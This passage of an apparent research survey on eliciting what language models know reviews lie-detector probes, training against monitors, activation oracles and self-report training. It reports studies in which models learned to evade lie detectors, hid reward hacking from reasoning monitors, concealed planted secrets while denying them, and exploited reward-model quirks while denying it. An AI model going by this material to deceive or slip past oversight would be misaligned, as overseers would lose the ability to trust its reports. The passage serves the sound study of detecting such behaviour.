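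The third test mixed math solutions with political value judgments that have no agreed answer. A good method would give the value judgments middling scores, but every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method was about as confident about them as about the math.

Combining several probes, or mixing labeled easy questions with unlabeled hard ones, helped in some cases but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues worry most that a developer may never notice such a failure. The methods are meant for questions without known answers, so nobody can measure their accuracy on those questions, and results on ordinary benchmarks will overstate it.

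### Whether a probe finds a belief

Even an accurate probe may not be reading what the model believes. The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann raised this objection in *Still no lie detector for language models* (2023; published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024, according to the references in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, 2025). Farquhar and colleagues summarize two of its conclusions, that CCS learned features unrelated to truth in some tests and that consistency alone can't guarantee that a probe has identified the truth.

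A probe that is correct about every capital city might still be tracking which sentences sound familiar, or which ones most writers would accept. As long as familiar sentences are true and unfamiliar ones false, it will score the same as a probe that tracks truth. Calling its output a belief therefore requires a further argument, for example that the model uses the feature the way a believer uses a belief.

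ARC replies that people can recognize clear failures without a definition of knowledge, such as when a reporter denies tampering even though the predictor has forecast its visible effects. Christiano and colleagues expected that eliciting knowledge only in such straightforward cases would achieve much of what safe deployment requires. The DeepMind experiments fit this view, because people can see without a theory of belief that a detector of the word "banana" isn't reporting on a film review.

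This reply is enough for rejecting a method but not for trusting one. A developer who finds no clear failures still has to judge whether the probe will keep tracking the truth on questions nobody can check, and the objection applies fully to that judgment.

Researchers have since looked for evidence that models have stable beliefs at all. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, treats a model as having a belief if it gives consistent answers to several related questions. Larger models pass this check more often, which makes it more reasonable to speak of their beliefs. But the check has the same limit as CCS, because a character the model is playing can also answer consistently.

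von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested that case directly. They had three language models play characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 responses that people reviewed. They then applied eight probes from earlier research, which are supposed to show whether a model's output is truthful. Many of them failed, particularly when they had to separate true from false answers given by the same character. Three years after the first Alice experiments, with newer models and probes built for the purpose, a simulated point of view could still mislead the probes.

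*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tests lie detectors on models that aren't role-playing. Cooney trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said, and confirmed each belief by reading the model's written reasoning and checking that the belief carried over to new tasks. When 31 models with up to a trillion parameters were only told to lie, detectors did better on the more capable ones. But every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on the 13 trained models. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

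Von Klinski and colleagues recommend training probes on data in which truth isn't correlated with other concepts, such as what a character believes. Developers can build such data for questions they can answer by including cases where the character is right and others where the character is wrong. To include the theft that nobody can detect, they would first have to know that the diamond was gone.

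## Lie detectors used as training signals

ARC's argument that the two routes are closely related assumes that a good check works equally well whether it is used to read a model or as a training loss. Researchers can test this assumption with lie detectors, which are usually probes that use a model's activations to flag deceptive answers. A developer can run a detector on a finished model, or use it during training to reward answers that don't set it off.

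Many safety researchers object to training a model against a lie detector. A detector that flags nothing normally suggests that the model isn't lying, but after such training it may only mean that the model's lies no longer resemble the ones the detector learned from. These researchers want to keep interpretability as a held-out check, a test that nobody uses to train the model it examines.

### Choosing a model and changing a model

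A held-out check can still affect which model a developer deploys. Suppose a developer trains 100 models by different methods, and 20 are honest. An audit passes every honest model and fails 90% of the dishonest ones. If the developer discards the models that fail, 20 honest and 8 dishonest models remain, so a model that passes has a 71% chance of being honest.

Now suppose they keep training each failed model until it passes, and that a tiny change to the weights is always enough. All 100 models then pass, but only 20% of them are honest. The audit is the same in both cases, but in the second, gradient descent changes the models in response to its results.

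The second figure is a worst case, because it assumes that learning to pass is always easier than becoming honest. The first may be too optimistic. Training methods often fail for the same reason, and if they all do, discarding models won't produce an honest one. Developers who use each audit to choose their next method also select for passing, though much more slowly than gradient descent.

ARC wants to use its checks in training, and its standard implies an answer to the objection, though ARC doesn't put it in these terms. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes a search for training strategies that rely on sensor tampering having a different mechanism from ordinary good outcomes. A method meant for the worst case already has to withstand optimization, because the breaker can choose any bad reporter that training might find. If a check survived that test,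 developers would have much less reason to keep it out of training.

The breaker found counterexamples to all five of ARC's own penalties, and many of today's probes fail even on models not trained against them. Until someone finds a check that can withstand optimization, it matters a great deal whether developers use their checks to read a model or to train it.

### One detector, used once and then many times

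The same lie detector can be informative as an audit but misleading as a reward. For example, a model might answer 1,000 awkward questions, half truthfully and half with lies. The detector misses 10% of lies and never flags a true answer. Used once, it flags 450 lies and passes 500 true answers and 50 lies, so about 91% of the answers that pass are true.

Next, the developers use the detector to set rewards. A true answer earns 1 and a lie that the detector catches earns −1. A lie that it misses earns 2, because people who don't notice a lie may like it better than the truth. Each update multiplies the share of each kind of answer by $e^{0.1\times\text{reward}}$ and rescales the shares so that they add up to 1. After *n* updates,

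$$\frac{\text{missed lies}}{\text{true answers}}=\frac{50}{500}\,e^{0.1n(2-1)}=0.1\,e^{0.1n}.$$

| Updates | True answers | Caught lies | Missed lies | Share of lies missed | Chance that a passing answer is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 450 | 50 | 10% | 91% |
| 10 | 718 | 87 | 195 | 69% | 79% |
| 20 | 570 | 9 | 421 | 98% | 58% |
| 40 | 155 | 0 | 845 | Over 99% | 15% |

The first ten updates make the model more honest, reducing its lies from 500 to 282. After that, lies rise while alarms keep falling, so a developer who watched only the detector would think the model was steadily becoming more honest.

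Missed lies take over because they earn more reward than the truth. If both earned 1, the ratio of missed lies to truthful answers would stay at 0.1, and the model would end up telling the truth 91% of the time. If missed lies earned only 0.1 more than the truth, instead of 1 more, they would still take over, but ten times more slowly. ARC's human simulator is close to these milder cases, since only labeling mistakes give it an advantage.

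### What decided between honesty and evasion

The example assumes that the model already tells some lies the detector misses, and that each update uses exact rewards. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested what happens in real language models, where neither assumption has to hold.

In a hypothetical setup, a developer has two kinds of labelers. The cheap ones prefer a lie to the truth if they don't notice the lie, while the expensive ones can recognize lies and prefer the truth. The developer can't afford to send everything to the expensive labelers, so it uses a lie detector to choose what they review.

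For the experiment, Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of about 65,000 examples. Each one gives the model background facts and a question, with a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, the model runs an app whose internal log records that it recommended unsuitable content to children. The chief financial officer asks if anything unusual happened recently. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive answer is that nothing unusual happened. An answer counts as deceptive only if the earlier text directly contradicts it.

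The experiment had five steps:

1. Using 5% of the examples, with correct labels, the researchers trained a logistic regression on activations from the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B.
2. They ran this detector on the remaining examples. Truthful answers earned 1, lies that it missed earned 2, and lies that it caught earned −1.
3. They turned these rewards into simulated preferences between the two answers. The labeler chose the truth with probability $e^{R_t}/(e^{R_t}+e^{R_d})$, where $R_t$ and $R_d$ are the rewards of the truth and the lie. This means the labeler prefers a missed lie 73% of the time. For a caught lie the paper gives 5%, though the stated rewards imply 12%.
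4. They trained the model on the preferences.
5. They asked it new questions, and GPT-4o judged whether the answers were deceptive. Its judgments agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

They compared two algorithms for step 4. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on the fixed pairs of answers, without having it write any of its own. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) first trains a separate reward model to predict the preferences. The main model then writes eight answers to each question, which can differ from those in the pairs, and training reinforces the ones that score above the group's average.

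The detector affected only the labels, and it always read the original model's activations, never those of the model in training.

#### The detector's accuracy

The table shows three of the trained models, each tested on 100 questions.

| Training algorithm | Share of lies the detector caught | Share of the trained model's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
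| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the models switched abruptly from mostly honest to lying more than 85% of the time at a detection rate between about 60% and 75%, depending on the setup. The detector used in training missed nearly all of these lies.

The rewards show that the dishonest models had adapted to the detector. If the detector catches a share *c* of ordinary lies, a model that lies without adapting earns an average of

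$$2(1-c)-c=2-3c.$$

A lie earns less on average than the 1 the model would get for the truth whenever the detector's catch rate, *c*, is above one third. At a catch rate of 57%, the average is 0.29. Lying 93% of the time therefore earns more than telling the truth only if the model has learned to favor lies that the detector misses.

The honest models are harder to explain, because under these rewards the best strategy is always to tell lies that escape the detector. More accurate detectors don't remove that incentive, but they leave the reward model with fewer examples of successful lies to learn from. In one set of runs, the reward model recognized about 55% of the undetected lies when the detector caught 70% of lies, and about 35% when it caught 88%. The models' rate of lying fell much further, from about 90% to nearly 25%, so Cundy and Gleave doubt that the shortage of examples fully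 explains the honesty.

Honesty here seems to have depended partly on weak optimization. When the researchers simulated a more capable reward model by giving theirs the exact rewards to learn from, the detector had to catch about 75% of lies to keep the main model honest, up from about 60%. Larger models might learn from fewer examples and so need still better detectors, but detectors also improve with model size. The chance that the detector ranked a random lie as more suspicious than a random truth rose from 98.1% in a model with 1 billion parameters to 99.5% in one with 70 billion. Full training runs on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend.

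#### Exploration and regularization

DPO models lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates. They lied gradually more often as the detector got worse, roughly in line with how often labelers preferred lies. They seem to have learned this frequency but not which lies the detector would miss. A model that never tries its own answers during training gets little information about which lies will go undetected.

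The other factor was how far GRPO could move the model from its starting point. Training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[R]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where π is the trained model, $\pi_0$ is the model before this stage of training, and the second term grows as their answers become less alike. In the ideal case, the solution is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

So β limits how much a high reward can increase the probability of answer *y* to question *x*. In the earlier example with 1,000 questions, training with β = 1 would get no further than the row for 10 updates, however long it ran.

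With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, about 90% of the models' answers were undetected lies when β was below 0.05, but the rate of lying fell towards zero as β increased. With a detector that caught about 90% of lies, β mattered much less. A high β protects against lying only if the starting model is honest, since the penalty would also keep a deceptive model deceptive. It may also be hard to maintain in large-scale training, where developers of reasoning models use ever lower values of β.

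#### Why developers might do it anyway

Cundy and Gleave call it generally unwise to optimize against a monitor, but expect developers to do something similar because it saves money. When half of all answers are lies, as in their main experiment, the developer could also reward honesty more than lying by sending the same number of answers to expensive labelers at random. With a detector that catches 80% of lies, a lie that isn't adapted to evade it gets an average reward of −0.4. For random checks, the paper gives −0.29, but its formula implies about 0.64. Both are below the reward of 1 for a truthful answer.

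The detector is more useful when lies are rare. If only a tenth of the answers were lies, the formula would give an average of 0.98 under random checks, so the model would lose almost nothing by lying. With the detector, the average would still be −0.4.

A developer could save even more by penalizing every flagged answer without expensive review. Early results for this version were similar, except that deception began to rise again once the detector caught more than 90% of lies. A detector that sensitive also flags many true answers. These false alarms may give the reward model extra information about what the detector responds to.

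The researchers recommend training with a lie detector only if it catches more than 90% of lies. Preferably, the training would also use an algorithm like DPO, a strong penalty for moving away from an honest model, and separate monitors that play no part in training. Their evidence comes from one dataset, simulated labelers, and a detector trained on the same kind of example it later judged.

The first recommendation is the hardest to follow for ELK. Cundy and Gleave could measure the detection rate because every lie contradicted text in the model's context. A developer can't measure it on questions whose answers nobody can check, so they wouldn't know whether it was above or below the tipping point.

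Training made the detector's alarm unreliable, but its scores still helped separate lies from true answers. Many of the lies told by the 93% deceptive model scored below the alarm threshold but well above typical true answers. A lower threshold would have caught them but also caused more false alarms.

A follow-up, *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026), used a more natural task, in which models learned to cheat on programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests, without any direct reward for lying. Some models again learned to evade the detector, while others stayed honest. A summary on Mohammad Taufeeque's staff page adds that a penalty from the detector can prevent evasion when combined with a strong enough limit on how far training moves the model. So β seems to matter beyond the first dataset.

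### A penalty that reached written reasoning

In October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a case in which a training signal accidentally affected a monitor. The case involved a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer, rather than its activations. Developers read this text to look for reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task. A penalty for taking shortcuts was meant for the model's work but also affected its reasoning.

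Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, measured by how often the model used words related to hacking. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. Meanwhile, features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common.

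If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end. Silent shortcuts would have increased from about 11 to 46, while those the model mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. Someone counting suspicious words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, even though it had become more common.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty probably caused the change. The run was small, though, and wasn't part of training any model Google released.

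The figures don't carry over directly to probes. A model can leave a sentence out of its reasoning and still take the shortcut, but if its decision depends on a pattern in its activations, it can't remove the pattern without affecting the decision. Activations might therefore be harder to disguise than words. But they might also contain many patterns that the decision doesn't depend on, and a probe trained on labeled examples may have learned one of those.

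thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes Google's policy of not training against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal. Google does use them to find and repair training tasks that reward cheating. A held-out check can thus help to improve training, because a repaired task no longer pays the model for the shortcut, whether or not the monitor would notice it. thezvi thinks such methods haven't applied enough pressure to do much damage to monitoring, but suspects that indirect pressure is one reason it is getting harder.

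### The case for training on internals

The best-known example of using probe scores as rewards is Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, which aims to reduce hallucinations, the false claims that language models make while sounding confident. Gemini 2.5, with web search, labeled the claims in a set of answers by the open model Gemma 3 12B. Goodfire then used the labels to train probes on Gemma's activations. Two probes find the claims and judge which are false. When they flag a claim as false, Gemma writes a correction or withdraws the claim. Two more probes grade the correction or withdrawal, and their grades are the reward.

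This is much cheaper than using Gemini as the judge. About 360 training steps cost roughly $2,500, which would have paid for only three to five steps with Gemini. The full system also wrote 32 versions of each correction and used the probes to choose between them. On 999 new prompts, it reduced hallucinations by 58%. Only about 10 points of that came from Gemma making fewer false claims in the first place, while 35 came from corrections that kept later text from building on an error and 12.5 from fixing individual claims.

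Goodfire ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of Gemma that read the trained model's text, so gradient descent couldn't raise the reward by altering the activations the probes examined. After training, the probes worked equally well on the trained model's own activations. Goodfire takes this as evidence that changing behavior was much easier than changing representations.

However, using a frozen copy is not enough by itself. Cundy and Gleave's detector also read only the original model, and their GRPO models still learned to get past it. The incentives may explain much of the difference. Their labelers preferred a lie that escaped the detector to the truth, whereas nothing in Goodfire's account suggests that a bad correction earned extra reward for fooling a probe. Goodfire's setup corresponds to the version of the earlier example in which a missed lie earns no more reward than the truth.

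*Drop the Act* (2026) describes a similar design for performative reasoning, which is the text a model writes after it can already give the right answer. Researchers find that point by interrupting the model at successive points in its reasoning, and label everything afterward as performative. They train a probe to detect such text from a frozen model's activations, and withhold the reward for an answer if the probe finds too much of it in the reasoning. An automatic checker still decides whether the answer is correct, so the probe cannot earn a wrong answer a reward.

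Earlier experiments gave mixed results. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) cites work in which a probe penalty reduced flattery, along with several studies in which models learned to evade detectors.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has defended research of this kind against critics who call it "the most forbidden technique". Nanda mainly argues that some of what developers most want is easier to specify through a model's internals than through its behavior. For example, a developer may want to reward a model for doing the right thing for the right reason, and not because it noticed a test. The model's behavior may look the same in both cases, which is also why ARC told its prize entrants to look inside the model.

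Nanda also thinks critics hold training on internals to a stricter standard than other training. All training optimizes an imperfect stand-in for what developers want, and most people accept this when the stand-in is behavior. Experiments can test whether it works for internals. And Nanda doesn't yet trust any lie detector enough to treat interpretability as a proven final test, so developers who avoid training on internals might be protecting a test they don't have.

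Gradient descent tends to make whatever change is easiest, so how training against a probe goes wrong depends on what else the model could learn. The probe has to be extremely robust if defeating it is the only way to do well at a task, but if the model can do nearly as well by behaving properly, the probe only has to make that the easier option. Nanda is therefore more hopeful about using internals to influence which of several good solutions a model learns than about using them to suppress something its other rewards encourage.

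Nanda worries more about passing gradients through a probe than about using its score as a reward. The gradients show exactly how to change the activations to lower the probe's score at each step, whereas a reward only indicates which answers scored well. Retraining the probe every hundred steps seems worse still, because it selects for a model that no such probe can read. If the probe is frozen instead, it might stop working, but researchers could probably train a new one afterwards.

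### The case for holding them back

The critics' best argument is that training on a model's activations removes the last independent check for hidden problems. Developers who train only on behavior can look for these problems in the model's written reasoning and, if that is unreliable, in its activations. Once they also train on the activations, they have rewarded the model both for behaving well and for not triggering the probe. Good results on both could then mean either that the model has improved or that it has learned to hide the problem.

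Critics also worry that a detector that appeared to stop reward hacking would be commercially valuable, so companies might adopt it before anyone had shown that other detectors still worked. Nanda replied that researchers could easily test this, and expected the difficulty of changing large training systems to delay adoption anyway. Others doubted that the difficulty would cause much delay, and one estimated that the change would take a few days of work. Many reward models already consist of a language model with a simple linear layer on top, which is much the same as a probe on the last layer.

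Nanda's reply to the main argument is that "internals" covers many tools. If one linear probe stops working, a nonlinear probe, a probe for another concept, or a model trained to describe activations might still work. This would answer the critics if the tools failed independently, since three detectors that each miss 10% of lies would then together miss only 0.1%. But if all three rely on the same pattern in the activations, training against one could disable the others, and together they might miss nearly every lie. The detectors' accuracy before training does not show whether they would fail independently.

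Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* takes a position between the two. It accepts that researchers may iterate against a detector, or even train against it, to study ways of removing misalignment. The more robust the detector, the more useful it considers this to be. This is close to ARC's implied answer, but treats robustness as a matter of degree.

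A probe can also stop working even when it is kept out of training. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), Taufeeque and colleagues found that probes' average score outside their original domain fell to 0.376 across four models after ordinary reinforcement learning, which never targeted the probes. Guessing would score 0.5, so the probes ranked answers the wrong way round more often than not.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* argues that the signal was still there, because a probe that ranks everything backwards is still tracking something related to the truth. The problem may be that the probe's training data came only from models complying with their instructions, so the data couldn't determine what a high score would mean when a model was lying. In one setup, probes trained on a mixture of honest and deceptive contexts separated true from false perfectly at the last layer, where the original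 probes scored close to zero. This held even for a model that had learned from its rewards to answer falsely in every relevant test. But training such a probe requires known examples of deception.

A held-out probe can also stay accurate when training makes a model dishonest. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained models on logic puzzles that ask whether a statement follows from given rules. A model gets a reward of *b* for saying that the statement follows, even without a proof. It gets *r* for saying that the statement doesn't follow, but only if it correctly lists everything that does. If it gets the list right with probability *p*, the honest answer to an underivable puzzle has an expected reward of *pr*, so bluffing that the statement follows earns more whenever *pr* is less than *b*. One model started with *p* = 0.77, so it would earn more by bluffing if the two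 rewards were equal. When honesty collapsed on the easier puzzles, a linear probe from before the training could still read the right answer from the model's activations. The training had changed the model's reports without erasing this information, and it hadn't rewarded the model for misleading the probe.

Researchers could measure how much using a detector as a reward weakens detection. They would give a model a known fault, collect several methods that can detect it, and train against just one. They would then measure how often the fault still occurred and how much worse the unused methods had become at finding it. If those methods still worked, developers could use one detector in training, even if that made it unreliable, and keep the rest for the audit.

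## Asking the model compared with decoding its activations

A lie detector can flag an answer as a possible lie, but it doesn't supply the truth. To find the truth, a researcher can question the model in a way that gets it to reveal what it withholds, or use a tool that turns its activations into words. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it, then compared the two approaches on those models.

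### Models with a planted secret

Cywiński and colleagues fine-tuned three families of models:

- The word-game models give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never say it. The word appears nowhere in the training data, so a model has to work it out from 300 conversations full of hints.
- The encoded-instruction model receives an ordinary question together with an instruction in Base64, a standard way of writing text as what looks like random characters. It follows both, for instance by answering in the style of a telegram, but won't reveal the instruction.
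- The gender models assume that the user is a woman or, in another version, a man. They recommend the daily iron intake for that sex but deny knowing the user's gender.

The researchers checked that the models had learned their secrets by giving them tasks that required the secret. The models did about as well as the original models did when the prompt stated the secret.

A smaller language model then acted as the auditor. It saw one exchange with the secret-keeping model and the output of one technique, then had to guess the secret. The researchers chose a weaker auditor because people will probably have to audit future systems using less capable models.

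Some techniques use only text. The researchers could write the first words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish the sentence. They could also have the model complete the user's next message, on the theory that training had taught it to keep secrets only when writing as the assistant. They also tried filling the prompt with examples of assistants revealing secrets.

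Other techniques use the activations. The logit lens takes the activations at a middle layer and shows which words the model would produce if its computation stopped there. Another technique finds the words whose vectors are most similar to the activations. The researchers also gave features from sparse autoencoders to the auditor, and tried adding random noise to the activations, hoping to disrupt whatever kept the secret hidden.

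The table shows the results when the prompt asked for the secret directly.

| What the auditor received | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question and answer | 1% | 13% | 50% |
| The best information from activations | 4% | 52% | 87% |
| The model's completion of its own reply | 4% | 96% | 95% |
| The model's completion of the user's message | 7% | 97% | 98% |

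Guessing the gender at random would be right 50% of the time. The figures for the encoded instruction measure how close the best of five guesses came to the real instruction.

Having the model continue text that someone else had started worked best in all three settings, especially when the text was the user's message. But on the secret word, even the best technique was wrong 93% of the time. Fine-tuning had strongly suppressed that one English word, and the success rate improved notably when the researchers asked for it in another language.

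The techniques that read activations had a disadvantage when the prompt asked directly for the secret word, because a model can refuse to answer without using its secret. They did much better when the prompt was an ordinary request for a hint. The auditor then guessed the word 42% of the time from the answer alone, and 85% of the time with information from the activations. The same information from the original model, which had no secret, didn't help. On the other two secrets, the best results from activations were about the same with either kind of prompt. In ARC's vault, the predictor has to use its knowledge of the robber to forecast the footage, so it couldn't leave that knowledge unused as a model that refuses a question can.

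How well asking worked also depended on the exact wording. Cywiński and colleagues tried ten ways to begin the gender model's reply, and in a preliminary test the success rates ranged from 45% to 88%. The average was 59%, not far above chance. They could choose the best opening because they knew the answers. With the encoded instruction, the choice made little difference, since all ten openings scored at least 98%.

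Writing the opening of a model's reply for it would solve only part of ELK, even if the technique were reliable. It gets around a refusal that somebody trained into the model, so it works when the model would otherwise tend to continue the text with the truth. If a model is given flawless footage of the diamond and a developer begins its reply with "In reality, the diamond is", the most natural continuation may be what a person who had watched the footage would write. The model would then be acting as a human simulator, with no concealment involved.

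### A reporter built to interpret another model

The logit lens produces lists of words that somebody still has to interpret. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) proposed training a language model, called the decoder, to answer questions about the activations of another model, called the target, in ordinary sentences.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes how the training works. A commercial language model writes a prompt that gives the target some attribute, such as a goal or a persona, along with a question about the attribute and the correct answer. The researchers run the prompt through the target and record the activations *h*. The decoder receives *h* and the question *q*, but not the prompt, and training makes the correct answer *a* more likely by lowering the average of

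$$-\log p_{\text{decoder}}(a\mid q,h).$$

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built a more general version. Their decoder's input contains the number of the layer the activations came from, a row of placeholder symbols and a question. At each placeholder, the software takes one activation *v* from the target, scales it to match the decoder's own activation *g*, and adds it:

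$$g' = g+\lVert g\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

They trained the decoders on about a million examples. Besides Pan's questions about prompts, these included yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, such as whether a film review is positive. Another task was to predict the words just before or after the ones the activations came from. Any text can supply examples of that task, so nobody needs to write the answers. Training took only ten hours on one high-end graphics chip for a model with 8 billion parameters.

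These oracles had never seen activations from a fine-tuned model, but they recovered some of the secrets that Cywiński and colleagues had planted. With the better of two questions the researchers wrote, an oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. On the encoded instruction it scored 59%, compared with 52%, which is still far below the 97% from beginning the user's message.

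Karvonen and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the tastes and origins of 100 invented people. Given activations from a prompt containing only a person's name, the oracles for the open models answered about 14% of open-ended questions correctly, compared with about 5% for a decoder with no special training. The fine-tuned models answered over 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly. When models don't withhold information, as here, there is little reason to decode their activations.

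An activation oracle is nearly the same as ARC's reporter. It takes a question and a model's internal state, and it learns to answer from questions whose answers its trainers already know. The main difference is that it is a separate model, while ARC's reporter is an extra head on the predictor. Pan and colleagues also use their decoder as a loss to change how the target model behaves, so the same tool can both read a model and train it. But if a decoder is a reporter, it should also face the problem ARC posed, that several kinds of reporter fit the same training data.

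### What else could produce the decoder's answers

The training questions are about text that the target has read, and whoever wrote the answers had that text too. A decoder could therefore learn to reconstruct the text from the activations and then answer as any reader of the text would. If $t(h)$ is the reconstructed text, its answers depend only on

$$p_{\text{decoder}}\big(a\mid q,t(h)\big).$$

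Researchers call this text inversion, and it closely resembles what the human simulator does with the footage. A decoder might also answer from its own general knowledge instead of the activations. A small reporter attached to a predictor would be less able to do this.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, found that both of these happen. They began with a standard test of facts, such as which currency a country uses. A decoder trained by Pan's method averaged 64% on activations from Llama 3.1 8B, and so did the same Llama model when given the original text and no activations. With Ministral 8B, the text alone gave 68% and the decoder 61%. The test therefore can't show that a decoder learned anything about the target model beyond what the target model had read.

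Next, the researchers trained targets on facts about invented people, which the decoder had no way to know. When the facts matched what a person's name would suggest, the decoder named the person's country correctly 72% of the time. When they shuffled the facts among the people, accuracy fell to 3%. The decoder's answers fitted the original facts better than the shuffled ones, the only ones the target had learned. When the names and facts were entirely made up, the decoder got nothing right.

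In the reverse experiment, the decoder had been trained on a set of made-up people who were absent from the target's training data. It should have found no answers about them in the target's activations, but it gave the "correct" answers 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so 12% is close to chance, but 45% is not. An auditor relying on those answers would have mistaken the decoder's knowledge for the target's.

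Li and colleagues used fairly small models, and the broader training of the activation oracles probably helps. The 14% score on invented people came from a version of the test with shuffled facts, so the oracles must have read something from the activations. But *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) tried the published oracles on more realistic tasks, with little success. In one test, a model was reasoning about ice cubes melting in a frying pan, and the oracle reported that the model was considering the number of eggs laid by two hens. Almost half of the answers in a varied sample were too vague to be wrong, for example that the model was "uncertain about its calculations".

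The researchers' most informative experiment changed the information given to the model while keeping the text the oracle decoded the same. They wrote pairs of puzzles, one complete and one missing a needed fact. For example, one version gave the length and width of a swimming pool and the other gave only its area. They then inserted the same neutral phrase into the model's reasoning about each version and gave the oracle the activations from that phrase alone. If the oracle was reading the model's state, it should often have reported missing information for one version and not the other. It gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases. The experiment doesn't establish that the activations at those phrases differed in the relevant way, so the oracle may not be entirely at fault. But it is the right kind of test, because a decoder that only reconstructs the nearby text can't pass it.

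On questions about topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle did at least as well without activations as with them. The oracle was a fine-tuned copy of a Chinese model and already contained the answers.

Later in 2026, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues tried to fix some of these problems in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, mostly with better training questions. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a passage of the target's written reasoning. Claude split the passage in two and wrote a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. The oracle then had to answer from the first part's activations. This training rewards the oracle for working out what the target is about to do, and the second part supplies the true answer. The new questions, together with changes to which layers the oracle reads and how strongly it receives the activations, raised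 its score on a new benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where zero is chance.

The improved oracles were more specific but still often invented details, so Bauer and colleagues recommend asking the same question several times. On the secret-word task, individual answers from an oracle were right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers took ten answers and accepted a word only if at least eight agreed, 94.3% of the accepted answers were right, but only about a fifth of cases produced an accepted answer. The filter works because wrong guesses vary. It wouldn't remove an error that the decoder makes every time, as it would if it answered the way a reader of the text would.

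Nothing in a decoder's training has so far reliably stopped it from giving answers that merely sound right. Researchers can catch such answers by changing what the target model knows while keeping the text the same, but only if they know what they changed.

### Training a model to report on itself

Developers can also train the target model to be honest about its own conduct. In late 2025, OpenAI published work on "confessions", in which a model does its task and then writes a separate report on whether it misbehaved. According to *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026), the central idea is to keep the reward for honesty separate from the reward for the task, and the resulting models rarely failed to report misbehavior.

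Separating the rewards removes an obvious reason to lie. If a model passes a programming test by cheating, it keeps the reward for passing whether or not it confesses, and confessing also earns the reward for honesty. But a judge still has to decide whether the confession was honest. If the judge can't detect the cheating, a denial earns as much as a confession, so training no longer favors confessing. ARC's baseline strategy has the same limitation.

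Researchers hope that models trained to be honest in cases people can check will also be honest in cases they can't. Some evidence supports this. Dietz and colleagues cite Self-Report Fine-Tuning, in which models trained to admit factual mistakes on simple questions also admitted to hidden objectives that the training did not cover.

Training a model to confess changes the same weights it uses for ordinary tasks, so it could also change how the model behaves when it isn't confessing. Dietz and colleagues avoid this by training an "honest persona" into a small set of additional weights, called a LoRA adapter, which stays off until the model has answered. The software then switches the adapter on and inserts an instruction to review the answer. The model then writes a review ending in "pass" or "fail", which the software deletes from the conversation so that it can't affect later answers. This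 is close to the design ARC asked for.

The researchers used six models to produce 28,321 training examples on 11 topics, such as flattery and made-up statistics. For each example, they gave a model a task with an instruction that encouraged a fault, like telling it not to upset the author of a bad essay. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote the correct review. Claude could compare the answer with the same model's answer under a neutral instruction, which an outside reviewer wouldn't normally have. The researchers kept only cases in which the model seemed aware of its fault. They acknowledge that nobody can observe what the model was thinking, and that training on mistakes it didn't make would teach the persona false associations.

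They tested the method on a copy of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had deliberately corrupted, using personas trained only on examples from that copy or from the uncorrupted original. The corrupted copy had learned in training about fictional quirks in the system that scores its answers, such as a preference for answers that mention the populations of countries. It exploits those quirks and denies doing so. Because the quirks are invented, an outsider has no reason to see a stray population figure as misconduct.

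| Reviewer | Corrupted answers it caught | Clean answers it passed |
|---|---|---|
| The corrupted model, without the persona | 0% | 100% |
| An ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46% | 98% |
| The honest persona | 97% | 95% |

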